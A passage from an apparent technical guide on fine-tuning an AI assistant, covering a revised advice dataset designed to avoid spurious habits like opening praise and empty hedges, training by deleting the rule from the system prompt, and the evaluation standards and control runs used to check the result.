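where $\pi$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, $g$ is how far their rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. If $g$ is about zero, the behaviour stays where the demonstrations left it, so a developer can't rely on later training to remove a harmless-looking tic. A related equation for the reward itself, fitted to one run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Reflection used forecasts of this kind to design filters and reward changes against unnecessary formatting and template-heavy answers.

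### The advice set, revised

The 200 invented pieces of advice had nearly every fault these remedies address. In a revised version, the developer keeps 200 requests for advice and adds 100 requests for other things.

| Feature | Original set | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that begin "Should I" | All 200 | 100 of those for advice, 50 of the others |
| Subjects | Money and work | Ten subjects, with pets and gardens kept back for testing |
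| Strongest objection differs from the usual one | 0 | 80 |
| Length of the advice | About 300 tokens | 20 to 600 tokens, with 40 answers kept to a length the user asked for |
| Opening praise | All 200 | None |
| Bullets | All 200 | 120 of the pieces of advice, 20 of the other answers |
| Empty closing hedge | All 200 | None |
| Specific hedge | None | Where the assistant's repeated answers disagree |

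Bullets are still more common in advice, because that is how this assistant writes. But 80 pieces of advice have an objection without bullets, and 20 other answers have bullets without an objection. A model that objected in every bulleted answer and no others would be wrong on 100 of the 300 examples.

To write the advice, the developer puts the rule in the system prompt and lets the assistant answer. A person checks each objection and, if the assistant has missed the strongest one, supplies a better one for the assistant to rewrite its answer around. Before training, the developer deletes the rule from the prompt so that the model learns to follow it unprompted. The assistant answers the other 100 requests without the rule, and those answers serve as both contrasting examples and replay. Giving the reason for the rule in some of the answers might help the model apply it more widely, but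 the wording should vary.

The answer about the student loan might now read "Yes, if you'd still have a few months' expenses left. The strongest reason against is that you can't get the money back if you lose your job." When a user asks "Should I see two lines if the test is positive?", the assistant just says yes and explains what the lines mean.

The developer should set the standards before seeing any results. These are reasonable ones for a rule of this kind:

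| Check | Standard |
|---|---|
| Openings and last sentences, before training | None is much more common than in the assistant's own answers |
| Objection and manner, before training | At least 20 examples with an objection and 20 without, for both short and long answers and with and without bullets |
| Advice on pets and gardens | Names the strongest objection nearly as often as the untrained assistant does with the rule in its prompt |
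| Questions that don't ask for advice | No more objections than before training |
| "One sentence, please" | One sentence that includes the objection |
| Other requested lengths | As close to the target as before training |
| Hedges | More common where repeated answers disagree |
| Science and mathematics scores | No clear fall |

The developer should run the tests on the trained model both with the product's real system prompt and without one, because extra context can hide a habit. A small sample can also hide one. If the model objects to none of 100 factual questions, the true rate of objections could still be as high as about 3 per cent, so a search like SURF is worth running even when every check passes.

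If objections appear in the model's answers to factual questions, the training set probably needs more contrasting examples. If the objection appears only in long answers, the set needs more short ones that include it. If the science score falls, the developer can add more replay. To tell whether the revision prevented these habits, the developer also needs to train a second copy on the original 200 examples and run the same tests on it, because the untrained assistant may have been unlikely to pick up some of them anyway.
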